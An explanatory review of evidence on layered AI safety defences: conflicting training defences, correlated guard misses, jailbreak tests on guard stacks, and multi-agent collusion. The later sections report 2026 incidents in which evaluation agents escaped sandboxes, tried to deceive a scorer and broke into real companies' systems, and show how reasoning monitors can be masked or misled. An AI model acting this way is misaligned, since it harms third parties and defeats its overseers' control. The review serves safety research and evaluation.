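The relative regression rate also misses cases in which the earlier defence stops the later one from working. On Qwen2.5-7B, NPO alone cut the privacy risk from 84% to 3%, but when applied after DPO it left the risk at 82%. RMU cut it to 18% alone but only to 80% after DPO. These are among the largest interactions in the data, yet neither pair counts as a conflict, because the model kept the safety gain from DPO. Both runs started from the same DPO-trained copy, so a single unusual training run could explain both.

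Some of the 81 improvements may also have come with more refusals of harmless requests, which ConflictEval did not measure. A model that declines almost everything will give few harmful answers. ConflictEval did test the pairs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and most scored within a few points of the original model, but a model can do well on such a test and still decline harmless requests.

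All six models are small. In each family, the larger model had fewer conflicts than the smaller one (3 versus 10 for Llama, 11 versus 13 for Gemma and 9 versus 11 for Qwen). Three comparisons are too few to establish a trend, particularly since the two models in the Llama and Gemma pairs also differ in generation.

### What happens inside the model

CrossRiskEval looked for neurons like the one in the stereotype example. For seven chosen cases, the researchers picked out neurons that seemed relevant both to the defence's target and to another risk, then raised and lowered each neuron's output. In every case they found between 30 and 185 "conflict-entangled" neurons, meaning neurons that pushed the two risks in opposite directions.

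In five of the seven cases, the defence had made the other risk worse. When the researchers reset the entangled neurons to their outputs in the undefended model, between 22% and 95% of the increase in risk disappeared. For this test, they measured the chance that the model would produce a telltale word such as "Yes" or "Sure" rather than judging whole answers.

The researchers then repeated the defence training in these five cases while freezing the entangled neurons' parameters, so that training could not change them directly. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, NPO had raised the share of harmful instructions that the model did not refuse from 37% to 50%, but with freezing the share rose only to 42%. Across the five cases, freezing removed between 35% and 196% of the increase in risk, where a figure above 100% means that the risk ended lower than it started. In one case where freezing removed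 the whole increase, there was little to remove, because the increase had been less than one percentage point. Every defence still met its own target. However, the researchers reported the effect of freezing on only one other risk in each case, so it might have increased risks that they did not check.

ConflictEval looks at the network's overall activity instead of single neurons. For safety, the researchers averaged the activity at each layer over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a direction in which the activity changes as requests become more harmful. They found directions for privacy and fairness in a similar way, then measured how far the earlier defence had shifted the activity along the relevant direction and whether the later defence shifted it further or pushed it back.

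Meng and colleagues examined 11 cases. In all eight where protection had weakened, the later defence shifted the model's activity in the opposite direction to the earlier one. In the other three, both defences shifted it in the same direction. However, the size of the opposing shift poorly predicted how much protection was lost. On Gemma-2-2B, NPO undid only about 5% of DPO's shift at the layer the researchers compared, but 70% of its protection. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAT's opposing shift was larger than NPO's original shift, yet it removed less than 5% of the protection. Opposing shifts are therefore at most part of the explanation, and Meng and colleagues claim only that they are one possible way for a conflict to arise.

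Their repair adds a penalty to the later defence's training. The penalty is zero if the activity stays the same or moves further in the earlier defence's direction, and grows with the square of any movement back. They tested it on six of the conflicts they had analysed.

| Model | Sequence | Earlier gain reversed, no penalty | With penalty | Later defence's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO, then RMU | 31% | −5% | 99.5% |
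| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO, then NPO | 23% | −43% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | DPO, then NPO | 70% | 0% | 96.9% |
| Gemma-7B | CAT, then NPO | 22% | −44% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO, then CAT | 4.5% | 0% | 100.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unbias, then CAT | 53% | −8% | 100.9% |

The penalty prevented the loss in all six cases and barely weakened the later defence. It may work by keeping the model closer to its earlier state, rather than for the reason its designers had in mind. In the last row, it helped even though the two defences relied on different layers of the network. Testing penalties along randomly chosen directions would help to separate these explanations.

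Changing the order is simpler where a developer can do it, but it doesn't always help. For DPO and NPO on Llama-3.2-1B, the safety risk is about 39% with the penalty and 26% with NPO applied first. On Gemma-2-2B, it is about 41% with the penalty and 61% with NPO first. Developers can also train for both goals at once, which Duddu and colleagues list among the existing ways to combine defences, but this means modifying the defences themselves.

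A developer can choose the order of the defences only if it knows before training starts that it will need both. A request to remove someone's data may arrive long after safety training is complete. The penalty suits that situation better, but calculating it requires a copy of the model from before the earlier defence was added. A company that builds on someone else's published model may not have that copy.

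## Experiments on several guards placed around an AI model

A company that cannot retrain a model can still put guards around it. A new guard cannot undo an older one the way further training can undo earlier training. However, two guards may miss the same harmful events, and a guard that rewrites a request changes what the model and the other guards receive.

### Two judges, or a judge and a set of rules

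Yang tested how often different guards miss the same actions. The test set contained 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that a guard should block. Five guards checked every action. One was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The other four were judges built on GPT-5.5 and the Claude models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%). If their errors were independent, about 6 actions (1.1%) would have got past both. Instead, 29 did (5.2%), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 75 actions, more than Opus did, but Opus caught all except 7 of those, close to the 8 expected if their errors were independent.

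To express such results as a number of layers, Yang works out how many independent layers would let through the same share of harmful actions. Each of these imaginary layers has the stack's average miss rate, g. This is a geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates. If the real stack misses a share P of harmful actions, then gⁿ = P, and the number of "multiplication-equivalent" layers is

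n = ln P ÷ ln g.

| Pair | g | P | ln P ÷ ln g | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% | 5.2% | −2.96 ÷ −2.25 | 1.32 |
| Rules and Opus | 11.9% | 1.25% | −4.38 ÷ −2.13 | 2.06 |

The two judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers (95% interval 1.16 to 1.49), and the rules with one judge to about 2.1 (1.72 to 2.48). The second figure is slightly above 2 because the rules and judge together missed one fewer action than expected if they failed independently.

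Using a judge from another company helped little. When Yang paired a judge from DeepSeek with each of the other four, each pair was worth only about 1.3 to 1.4 layers. All five of the original guards missed the same two harmful actions out of 560. If their errors were independent, all five should miss the same action no more than about once in 26,000 harmful actions.

The result for the rules may not carry over to other settings. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one, so Yang does not claim that they are independent. The actions also came from the same project as the rules. Every guard missed most of the 558 risky commands from another team, and each pairing of the rules with a judge fell only about midway between complete overlap and independence. None of these tests involved an attacker who adapts to the guards.

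### A better rule set that added nothing

The layer count measures how much guards overlap, not how many harmful actions they stop. Two independent guards that each miss half of all harmful actions count as two layers, yet they let a quarter through. Yang's rules missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in a test set about cloud computing, which they were not designed for. Even if the rules were fully independent of a judge, they could stop only about half of the harmful actions it let through.

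The benefit of adding a guard also depends on which guards are already there. The three Claude judges together failed to stop 32 of the 560 harmful actions. Adding the GPT-5.5 judge stopped 13 of these, while adding the rules stopped 28, even though the rules alone failed to stop more harmful actions than GPT-5.5 alone (13.9% compared with 9.8%).

Yang then added a pack of cloud computing rules to the rule set. This cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the larger set still stopped only the same 28 actions as before. Nearly all of the improvement was on the cloud test set, where all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. The pack therefore fixed a weakness in the rules that the stack as a whole did not have. It also made the rules' remaining misses overlap more with the judges' misses, which lowered the layer count for each pair on that test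 set.

A much cruder guard, a list of 50 patterns, missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone, but it stopped two of the 32 that got past the Claude judges. Someone selecting layers by their separate accuracy would have chosen the cloud pack and ignored the list.

In the counts of 32, 28 and 13, an action is counted as missed if the judge passes it to a human reviewer instead of blocking it. GPT-5.5 passed 47 of the 560 actions to a reviewer. If the reviewer stopped all 47, GPT-5.5's miss rate would fall from 9.8% to 1.4%, and it would look like the best of the five guards. Yang did not test human reviewers, so the true rate is unknown. It would depend partly on how many unimportant alerts the reviewer also had to read, as it does for nurses in intensive care. Counting these actions as stopped instead of missed barely changes the results for the two pairs in the table.

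Changing the model used as a judge can greatly affect the judge's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions and raised 4 false alarms among 379 harmless ones. In a separate run, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions but raised 76 false alarms. In both runs, the judges missed many of the same actions as one another, but few of those the rules missed.

### Similar guards or hard cases

Judges may miss the same actions because they learned from similar text, or because some actions are hard for any guard to recognise, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. Yang tried to separate these explanations by using the other guards' misses as a measure of difficulty, but the result was inconclusive. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which guards went into the measure and how reviews counted.

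In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) aimed an automated attack at Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, using 100 harmful requests. As a control, they repeated the attack three times without any guard and checked whether the same requests succeeded each time. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62.

They then put seven guards around the model, one at a time, and ran the attack against each:

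- two filters that look for unusual text in a request;
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity;
- an instruction that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests;
- an aggregator, which has the model answer several slightly altered copies of a request and follows the majority;
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classifies both requests and answers, called the classifier below.

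The correlations between pairs of guards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the classifier, which stopped nearly everything. The difficulty of the requests accounts for 71% of the average correlation, and the results of two attacks on a model with no guard were just as strongly correlated. The correlations alone therefore don't show that the guards share weaknesses.

Guards that block nothing can also look strongly correlated. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every guard the same 800 attack prompts, one filter and one probe blocked none of them. The correlation between their failures was exactly 1, because both passed every prompt to the same unguarded model.

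### Seven guards together

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the assembled stack and four pairs of guards. With no guard, the attack succeeded on 74% of attempts. The next table compares each stack with its best single guard. It also gives a predicted success rate, which is the share of requests that succeeded against every guard when each worked alone.

| Guards in the stack | Best guard alone | Predicted | Measured |
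|---|---|---|---|
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| One probe and the refusal instruction | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| One text filter and the aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six guards, without the classifier | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs let through fewer attacks than its stronger guard did alone. With 300 attempts per stack, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but not one as large as would be expected if the guards failed independently. The six-guard stack did better than its best guard alone, by about 7 percentage points.

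Every stack except the full one let through clearly more attacks than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to guards interacting, but their own control suggests a simpler explanation for the pairs. The attack involves chance, so a request may fail in one run and succeed in the next. If two runs against the unguarded model each succeed 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, the formula for joint misses shows that both succeed on only 67% of requests. Treating those two runs as two guards would give a predicted rate of 67%, although the true rate with no guard is 74%. This 7-point error is about as large as the gaps for the four real pairs, which range from 7 to 9 points. The attack results therefore do not show that one guard disturbs another.

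The results for harmless requests do show an interaction between the guards. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests with no guard. When the guards ran one at a time, 60 of the 100 requests were refused with at least one of them. When the guards ran together, 83 were refused, including all of those 60 and 23 that had not been refused with any single guard. Luck in finding attack prompts cannot explain this, because nobody was searching for prompts and the count was the same in all three runs.

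The likely explanation is that some guards change what the others receive. The refusal instruction alters the model's instructions, and the aggregator replaces the request with altered copies. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The probes also read internal activity that the other guards have already changed. On another set of 400 harmless requests, single guards accounted for refusals of 90% of the requests, but the full stack refused 99.5%.

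The total number of refusals would not have revealed this interaction. The stack refused 83 of the first 100 requests, close to the 81 expected if the guards' false refusals were independent. The totals match closely because two effects nearly cancelled out. The guards refused many of the same requests, which lowered the total, and combining them created new refusals, which raised it. Only a check of individual requests revealed both effects.

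Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses more readily. The seven-guard stack stopped all 300 attacks on it, but also refused all 500 harmless requests. Without the classifier, the stack let through 6% of attacks, compared with 5% for its best single guard. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than the models companies now deploy, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The interaction depends on guards that alter a request or an instruction, and a newer model could have such guards too.

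A low score for the whole stack can also hide how much the stack depends on one layer. The full stack on Vicuna let through 2% of attacks and the classifier alone let through 3%, so the other six guards added little that the test could detect. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a different kind of automated attack, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. It succeeded on 22% of attempts with no guard and 19% against the classifier. A stack that reached the same 2% through several effective guards might have held up better.

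### Guardrails and an adviser in a simulated control room

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared stacks with single guards, whereas *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations of two layers. It simulated a nuclear power plant run by a team of AI agents, all using the same language model, while an attacker sent the team up to ten messages per session. A session ended in harm if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core. The simulator determined this from the plant's state, without relying on an AI judge.

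One optional layer was a stack of ten guardrails, including a two-person check on important actions and a limit on how many messages each sender could send. The other was a safety adviser, an extra agent that reviewed the team's decisions and could object to them but not veto them. Lee and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini with the plant running steadily and again after a small coolant leak. Each combination had about 72 sessions, and the table shows the share that ended in harm.

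| Layers | Claude, steady | GPT, steady | Claude, leak | GPT, leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.2% | 26.4% | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Guardrails only | 33.3% | 20.8% | 44.4% | 29.2% |
| Adviser only | 33.3% | 18.1% | 33.3% | 40.3% |
| Both | 43.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Difference of differences, in points | +14.7 | −11.1 | −3.6 | −16.7 |
| Rough standard error, in points | 11 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

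In the steady plant, either layer alone seemed to help Claude slightly, but the two together were worse than neither. The difference of differences is 43.1 − 33.3 − 33.3 + 38.2, or +14.7 points, which suggests that the layers interfered with each other. For GPT it is 1.4 − 20.8 − 18.1 + 26.4, or −11.1 points, so the same layers seem to have reinforced each other on that model.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The variance of each percentage is roughly p(1−p)/72. Adding the four variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 11 points for Claude and 9 for GPT. Both results are about 1.3 standard errors from zero, so neither clearly shows an interaction. The 95% intervals run from about −8 to +37 points for Claude and from −28 to +6 for GPT. These figures are rough because Lee and colleagues used 36 attack strategies twice each, not 72 unrelated ones.

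The leak scenario adds to the doubt about Claude because the sign reverses there. For GPT the sign stays negative, and the average over both scenarios is about two standard errors below zero, which is weak evidence that the layers reinforce each other. Comparing the effects as ratios makes this evidence somewhat stronger in the steady plant. If the layers' effects had simply multiplied, about 10 of GPT's 72 sessions with both layers would have ended in harm, but only one did. However, that cell is the most extreme of the sixteen, and selecting the most extreme result tends to overestimate the effect. Lee and colleagues advise repeating the test before relying on the result.

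In the steady plant with the adviser present, adding guardrails cut the share of GPT's sessions that were harmful from 18.1% to 1.4%, a fall of 16.7 percentage points with a standard error of about 5. The guardrails very probably helped in that setting, but it is less certain that they helped more because the adviser was there.

In Lee and colleagues' results, adding guardrails lowered GPT's rate of harm in three of the four possible comparisons and raised it in the other. For Claude, it raised the rate twice, lowered it once and left it unchanged once. The researchers conclude that the model determines whether guardrails help or harm, but the effect also varied within each model.

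They also suggest why the layers might have worked badly for Claude. The guardrails act on clearly structured requests for action, and Claude may have written more of its harmful messages as ordinary prose. In the session logs, the adviser running on Claude also approved many malicious requests that the GPT adviser rejected. The first explanation could account for the guardrails having no effect, but not for their increasing harm. The second does not explain why, without guardrails, Claude's team did slightly better with the adviser than without it. There may be little to explain if the 43.1% was partly bad luck.

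### Whether different models fail on different attacks

Yang found that judges from different companies tend to miss the same actions. Lee and colleagues are more hopeful about the teams in their control room. They replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models, and each model failed in 9% to 12% of them. At least one model failed in 50 of the sessions, but all four never failed in the same one. Lee and colleagues describe the failures as almost disjoint, and suggest that a panel of different models could block any action that one of its members objects to.

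These results are close to what would happen if the models failed independently. At these failure rates, independent failures would produce about 55 sessions that defeat at least one model and an expected 0.02 that defeat all four. The observed number that defeated at least one was 50, so the failures overlapped slightly more than independent ones would. Independence would still help a panel, but Lee and colleagues ran each model only once. If the same model would fail on different sessions in a second run, some of the apparent variety comes from chance rather than differences between models.

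The paper describes the panel's perfect score as an upper limit. An attacker could adapt to the panel, and the paper does not measure how many legitimate actions four vetoes would block. The false refusals that Alotaibi and Ahmed reported show that this number can be high.

### The same guard on different models

A guard also works alongside the model's own safety training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences one at a time on six fairly small open models. Their results show how each defence affects the model, but not how two defences combine. The table gives some results for Mistral-7B.

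| Defence | Unsafe requests answered | Everyday questions refused outright | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2% | 55% |
| LlamaGuard: a second model checks the answer | 26% | 2% | 55% |
| PPL: a filter rejects improbable text | 28% | 43% | 55% |
| SmoothLLM: the model answers several altered copies | 28% | 4% | 44% |
| Self-Paraphrase: the model rewords the request first | 31% | 2% | 32% |
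| Intention Analysis: the model first considers what the user wants | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| Self-Defend: the model first checks the request for harm | 1% | 68% | 1% |

Self-Defend blocked nearly all unsafe requests, but also two thirds of everyday questions. Maths scores fell sharply under both Self-Defend and Intention Analysis. A fall to 1% may mean that the marking program did not recognise the format of the answers, rather than that the model could no longer do the maths. The effect is much the same for a user who needs answers in the format the program expected.

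On all six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, PPL refused between 43% and 45% of everyday questions and barely reduced the number of unsafe requests answered. They recommend PPL as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants because it takes little compute and preserves accuracy on tests, but these results are evidence against that. The safety test may be unfair to PPL, which looks for strange text rather than plainly worded harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a similar filter stopped every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. But PPL would still refuse these everyday questions, whatever the attack.

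The same defence could make one model safer and another less safe. PriorityGoal, an instruction that puts safety first, cut the share of unsafe requests that a DeepSeek model answered from 18% to 8%, but raised it from 8% to 26% on a Llama model. Self-Paraphrase, which rewords requests, raised the share on five of the six models, most of all on Llama, where it went from 8% to 32%. Zhang and colleagues explain that rewording often preserves harmful intent. That would account for a lack of improvement, but not for the increase in unsafe answers. Rewording may also remove phrases that the model learned to recognise in safety training, which would be a case of masking. Testing this would require checking which phrases disappear from the requests that the model then answers.

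Guards also take time and computing power. SmoothLLM increased response time and energy use on Llama by more than 400%, because it makes the model answer each prompt several times. A guard can also be overloaded, which may delay or stop the system behind it.

### Guards for groups of agents

Companies increasingly run several AI agents together, and a guard that works on one agent may not work on a group. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built a test framework for such groups that lets researchers switch on several defences at once. They compared four types of defence: stricter instructions, a monitor that checks each action separately, a guardian agent that also considers earlier actions, and a design that isolates one model from another.

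In Hagag and colleagues' coding task with one compromised agent, the monitor and the guardian agent cut the attack's success rate by 60 percentage points. Neither gave measurable protection when agents colluded, and none of the four defences worked against every threat tested. Collusion is hard to detect because each agent's action can look harmless by itself. If a developer tested these two defences only on a compromised agent, both would look very effective. Using both would probably still leave the group open to collusion, unless together they detected something that neither detected alone.

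## AI systems in testing and use: incident reports and developers' figures

In the laboratory studies of guards, researchers chose which safeguards to switch on and counted the misses. Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models. The fullest accounts from 2026 describe safety tests in which AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations.

Cyber evaluations measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers run them before release to decide which safeguards a model will need, so the tests are a safety layer too. But a safeguard that blocks hacking would also hide how well the model can hack, which is a form of masking. Developers therefore switch those safeguards off and test the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep it away from the internet. If the sandbox fails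 to contain the model, the safeguards that might have limited the damage are off.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI, they lacked three safeguards that it uses in its products: classifiers that block dangerous hacking, instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions.

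The sandbox blocked direct access to the internet. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal store of software packages to use instead of public ones. The store had flaws that nobody knew about, and it became the agents' main route to the internet. Agents that should have been isolated from one another also used it to exchange messages. The store was safer than letting agents download software directly but more dangerous than giving them no software at all, so whether it counts as an added hazard depends on which alternative it is compared with.

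OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs several independent controls, because agents would then have to get past all of them simultaneously. But these agents could get past controls one at a time. One took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, was stopped by a separate block on network traffic, and later got past that too. Agents also told one another what had worked. Much therefore depended on whether someone responded to the first attempts.

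OpenAI staff saw some of those attempts. Around 26 May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the evaluation, but they advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the package store, so they shut it down and rebuilt it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents reached the internet again. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July.

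Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The signals may have been harder to interpret because the test involved hacking, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working.

### A check that did not exist

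METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

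The instructions told each agent to exploit one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents were assigned a weakness that nobody could exploit. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. Most of what they did next was an attempt to understand or deceive the scorer. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find details of how the scorer worked.

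As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could probably have submitted their answers and passed. Expecting a safeguard seems to have led the agents from simple cheating to attacking another company.

A real check would have given the agents the same reason to attack, but with no check, cheating would be easy and the test results worthless. Removing the impossible tasks would make more sense. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Working time may explain some of that difference, since agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board.

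### Open networks and a false statement

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring but kept the models' safety training.

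These models could reach the internet without defeating a sandbox, because a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by the testing company Irregular, connected to it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. The incidents are therefore mainly failures of a single layer of containment, with most of the other layers deliberately left out.

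The instructions made matters worse by stating that the models had no internet access. This would have been true and harmless in a sealed sandbox. With the network open, it gave the models a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise, which could weaken the effect of their safety training. One model, Claude Mythos 5, wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems.

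In July, Anthropic put much of the blame on the false statement. It later re-ran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, and the results suggested that the statement mattered less. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. The table gives Anthropic's figures for how often Opus 4.7 continued to act against that company in the re-runs.

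| Evidence added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| An instruction from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

Rules about permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior far more than facts about its surroundings did. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The re-runs support that advice for Opus 4.7, but they all started from a single transcript, so they cannot show how well it would work elsewhere.

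Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run, and it also broke into a third party's computer. A working exit might have ended the run before any harm, and a sealed network would have prevented the break-in even if the exit was broken. The two faults seem to have had separate causes, so this looks like two failures coinciding by chance, as in the Swiss cheese model, rather than one layer disabling another.

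OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a misconfigured environment at the testing company Irregular. Irregular said it had unintentionally given models internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Competing companies can share a cause of failure if they hire the same tester, just as one faulty CrowdStrike update could crash computers in unrelated businesses.

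Better configuration would not have prevented every case. Anthropic also describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The Institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the sandbox was working as intended.

### When written reasoning stops being a warning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI models to monitor that reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Training can undermine this safeguard. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it can earn the reward either by behaving better or by no longer writing down what it plans to do.

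Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 runs, and its reasoning reveals this in 80 of them. Developers then train the model with a penalty for any reasoning that mentions misbehaviour. Afterwards, the model misbehaves in only 50 runs, but its reasoning reveals this in just 10. The monitor's alerts have fallen by almost 90%, although misbehaviour has only halved. Because the training has masked the sign that the monitor relies on, the number of missed cases has doubled, from 20 to 40.

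For this reason, Anthropic tries not to train on its models' reasoning, but in spring 2026 it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the error to several misconfigurations and added technical measures to prevent a repeat. Rewards can also make other signs less reliable. During the training of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a reward meant to encourage honesty led the model to add excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of that training after finding this and similar behaviour.

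OpenAI also tries to avoid training on reasoning, according to Wijk and colleagues. In the Hugging Face transcripts, many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions but showed no similar interest in falsifying their reasoning. They often wrote openly about whom they wanted to deceive. Wijk and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training practice may explain this, although the agents might have picked up ideas elsewhere about how scorers work. Nobody ran the same test on an otherwise identical model trained to make its reasoning look good.

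A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even without such training. Anthropic ran new monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, and those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case. The reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, which led the monitors to adopt the model's mistake and conclude that no real harm was taking place. A nurse who hears the expected dose before checking it can be misled in a similar way.

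The same reasoning had also influenced Anthropic's investigators. In July, they reported that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. They later wrote that they should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer's responses one at a time, without the earlier reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. A monitor that sees only actions and responses might therefore catch cases that a monitor of reasoning misses. But it should not replace one that reads reasoning, because the OpenAI agents' reasoning revealed their plans to deceive the scorer.

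### What the missing guards might have done, and what they cost

Both companies say their usual safeguards would have caught most of the behaviour. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on some of the Hugging Face transcripts and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. In a separate experiment, models attacked systems outside the exercise less than 1% as often with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's coding product as without them. OpenAI calls both results preliminary.

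Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it first reported, and that the classifiers that check actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Like the figure for OpenAI's reviewer, each of these results covers a single layer, not a complete stack. The reduction to less than 1% does not measure a complete stack either. It came from changing the instructions and the software together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

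Running a guard on an old transcript also doesn't show whether the agent, once blocked, would have given up or looked for another way. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store, the agents found a new route within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

A guard's false alarms matter too, since a monitor that flagged every action would also have caught every incident. Wijk and colleagues met this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts in their investigation. Its cyber classifiers interfered with the work until OpenAI gave them access without the classifiers. The work was meant to improve safety but involved reading about hacking, so this was a kind of false refusal. Anthropic similarly reduces its cyber safeguards for some partners who do defensive work. False alarms can therefore create a gap in protection, because the people with the best reasons for an exemption then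 work with the least restricted models.

Alerts also take up people's time. In spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training exercises faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged exercises that were broken or that rewarded cheating, and a person had to judge each flag. Some reviewers dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so faulty exercises stayed in use. The reviewers may have resembled the hospital nurses who responded more slowly after many unimportant alarms, although unclear criteria could also explain their mistakes. Anthropic stopped all changes to its exercises for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them during the pause.

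A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time faces the same difficulty. OpenAI's automatic reviewer checks actions that need extra permission and either blocks a risky one or asks the user to confirm it. Such a filter could spare people many requests, but it improves safety only if they judge the remaining ones more carefully or if it blocks actions they would have approved. The approval rate alone cannot show how carefully people judge requests. If 2% of requests are dangerous, someone who judges every request correctly approves 98%, while someone who approves everything reaches 100%.

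OpenAI's staff should also now pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who let the evaluation continue in June would have needed a reason to do so. But each false alarm could stop legitimate work, so the rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common.

### Who investigates, and what they can compare

OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how effective the safeguards were, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that while editing they considered how the report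 might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators. They relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts and expect that some errors remain.

Shortly before it agreed to these terms, METR had called for broader inquiries to establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

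The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches for them. Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity, but that search was also automated. The six runs found in the first search amount to about one in 23,500. That rate applies to hacking tests with the safeguards off, so it is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

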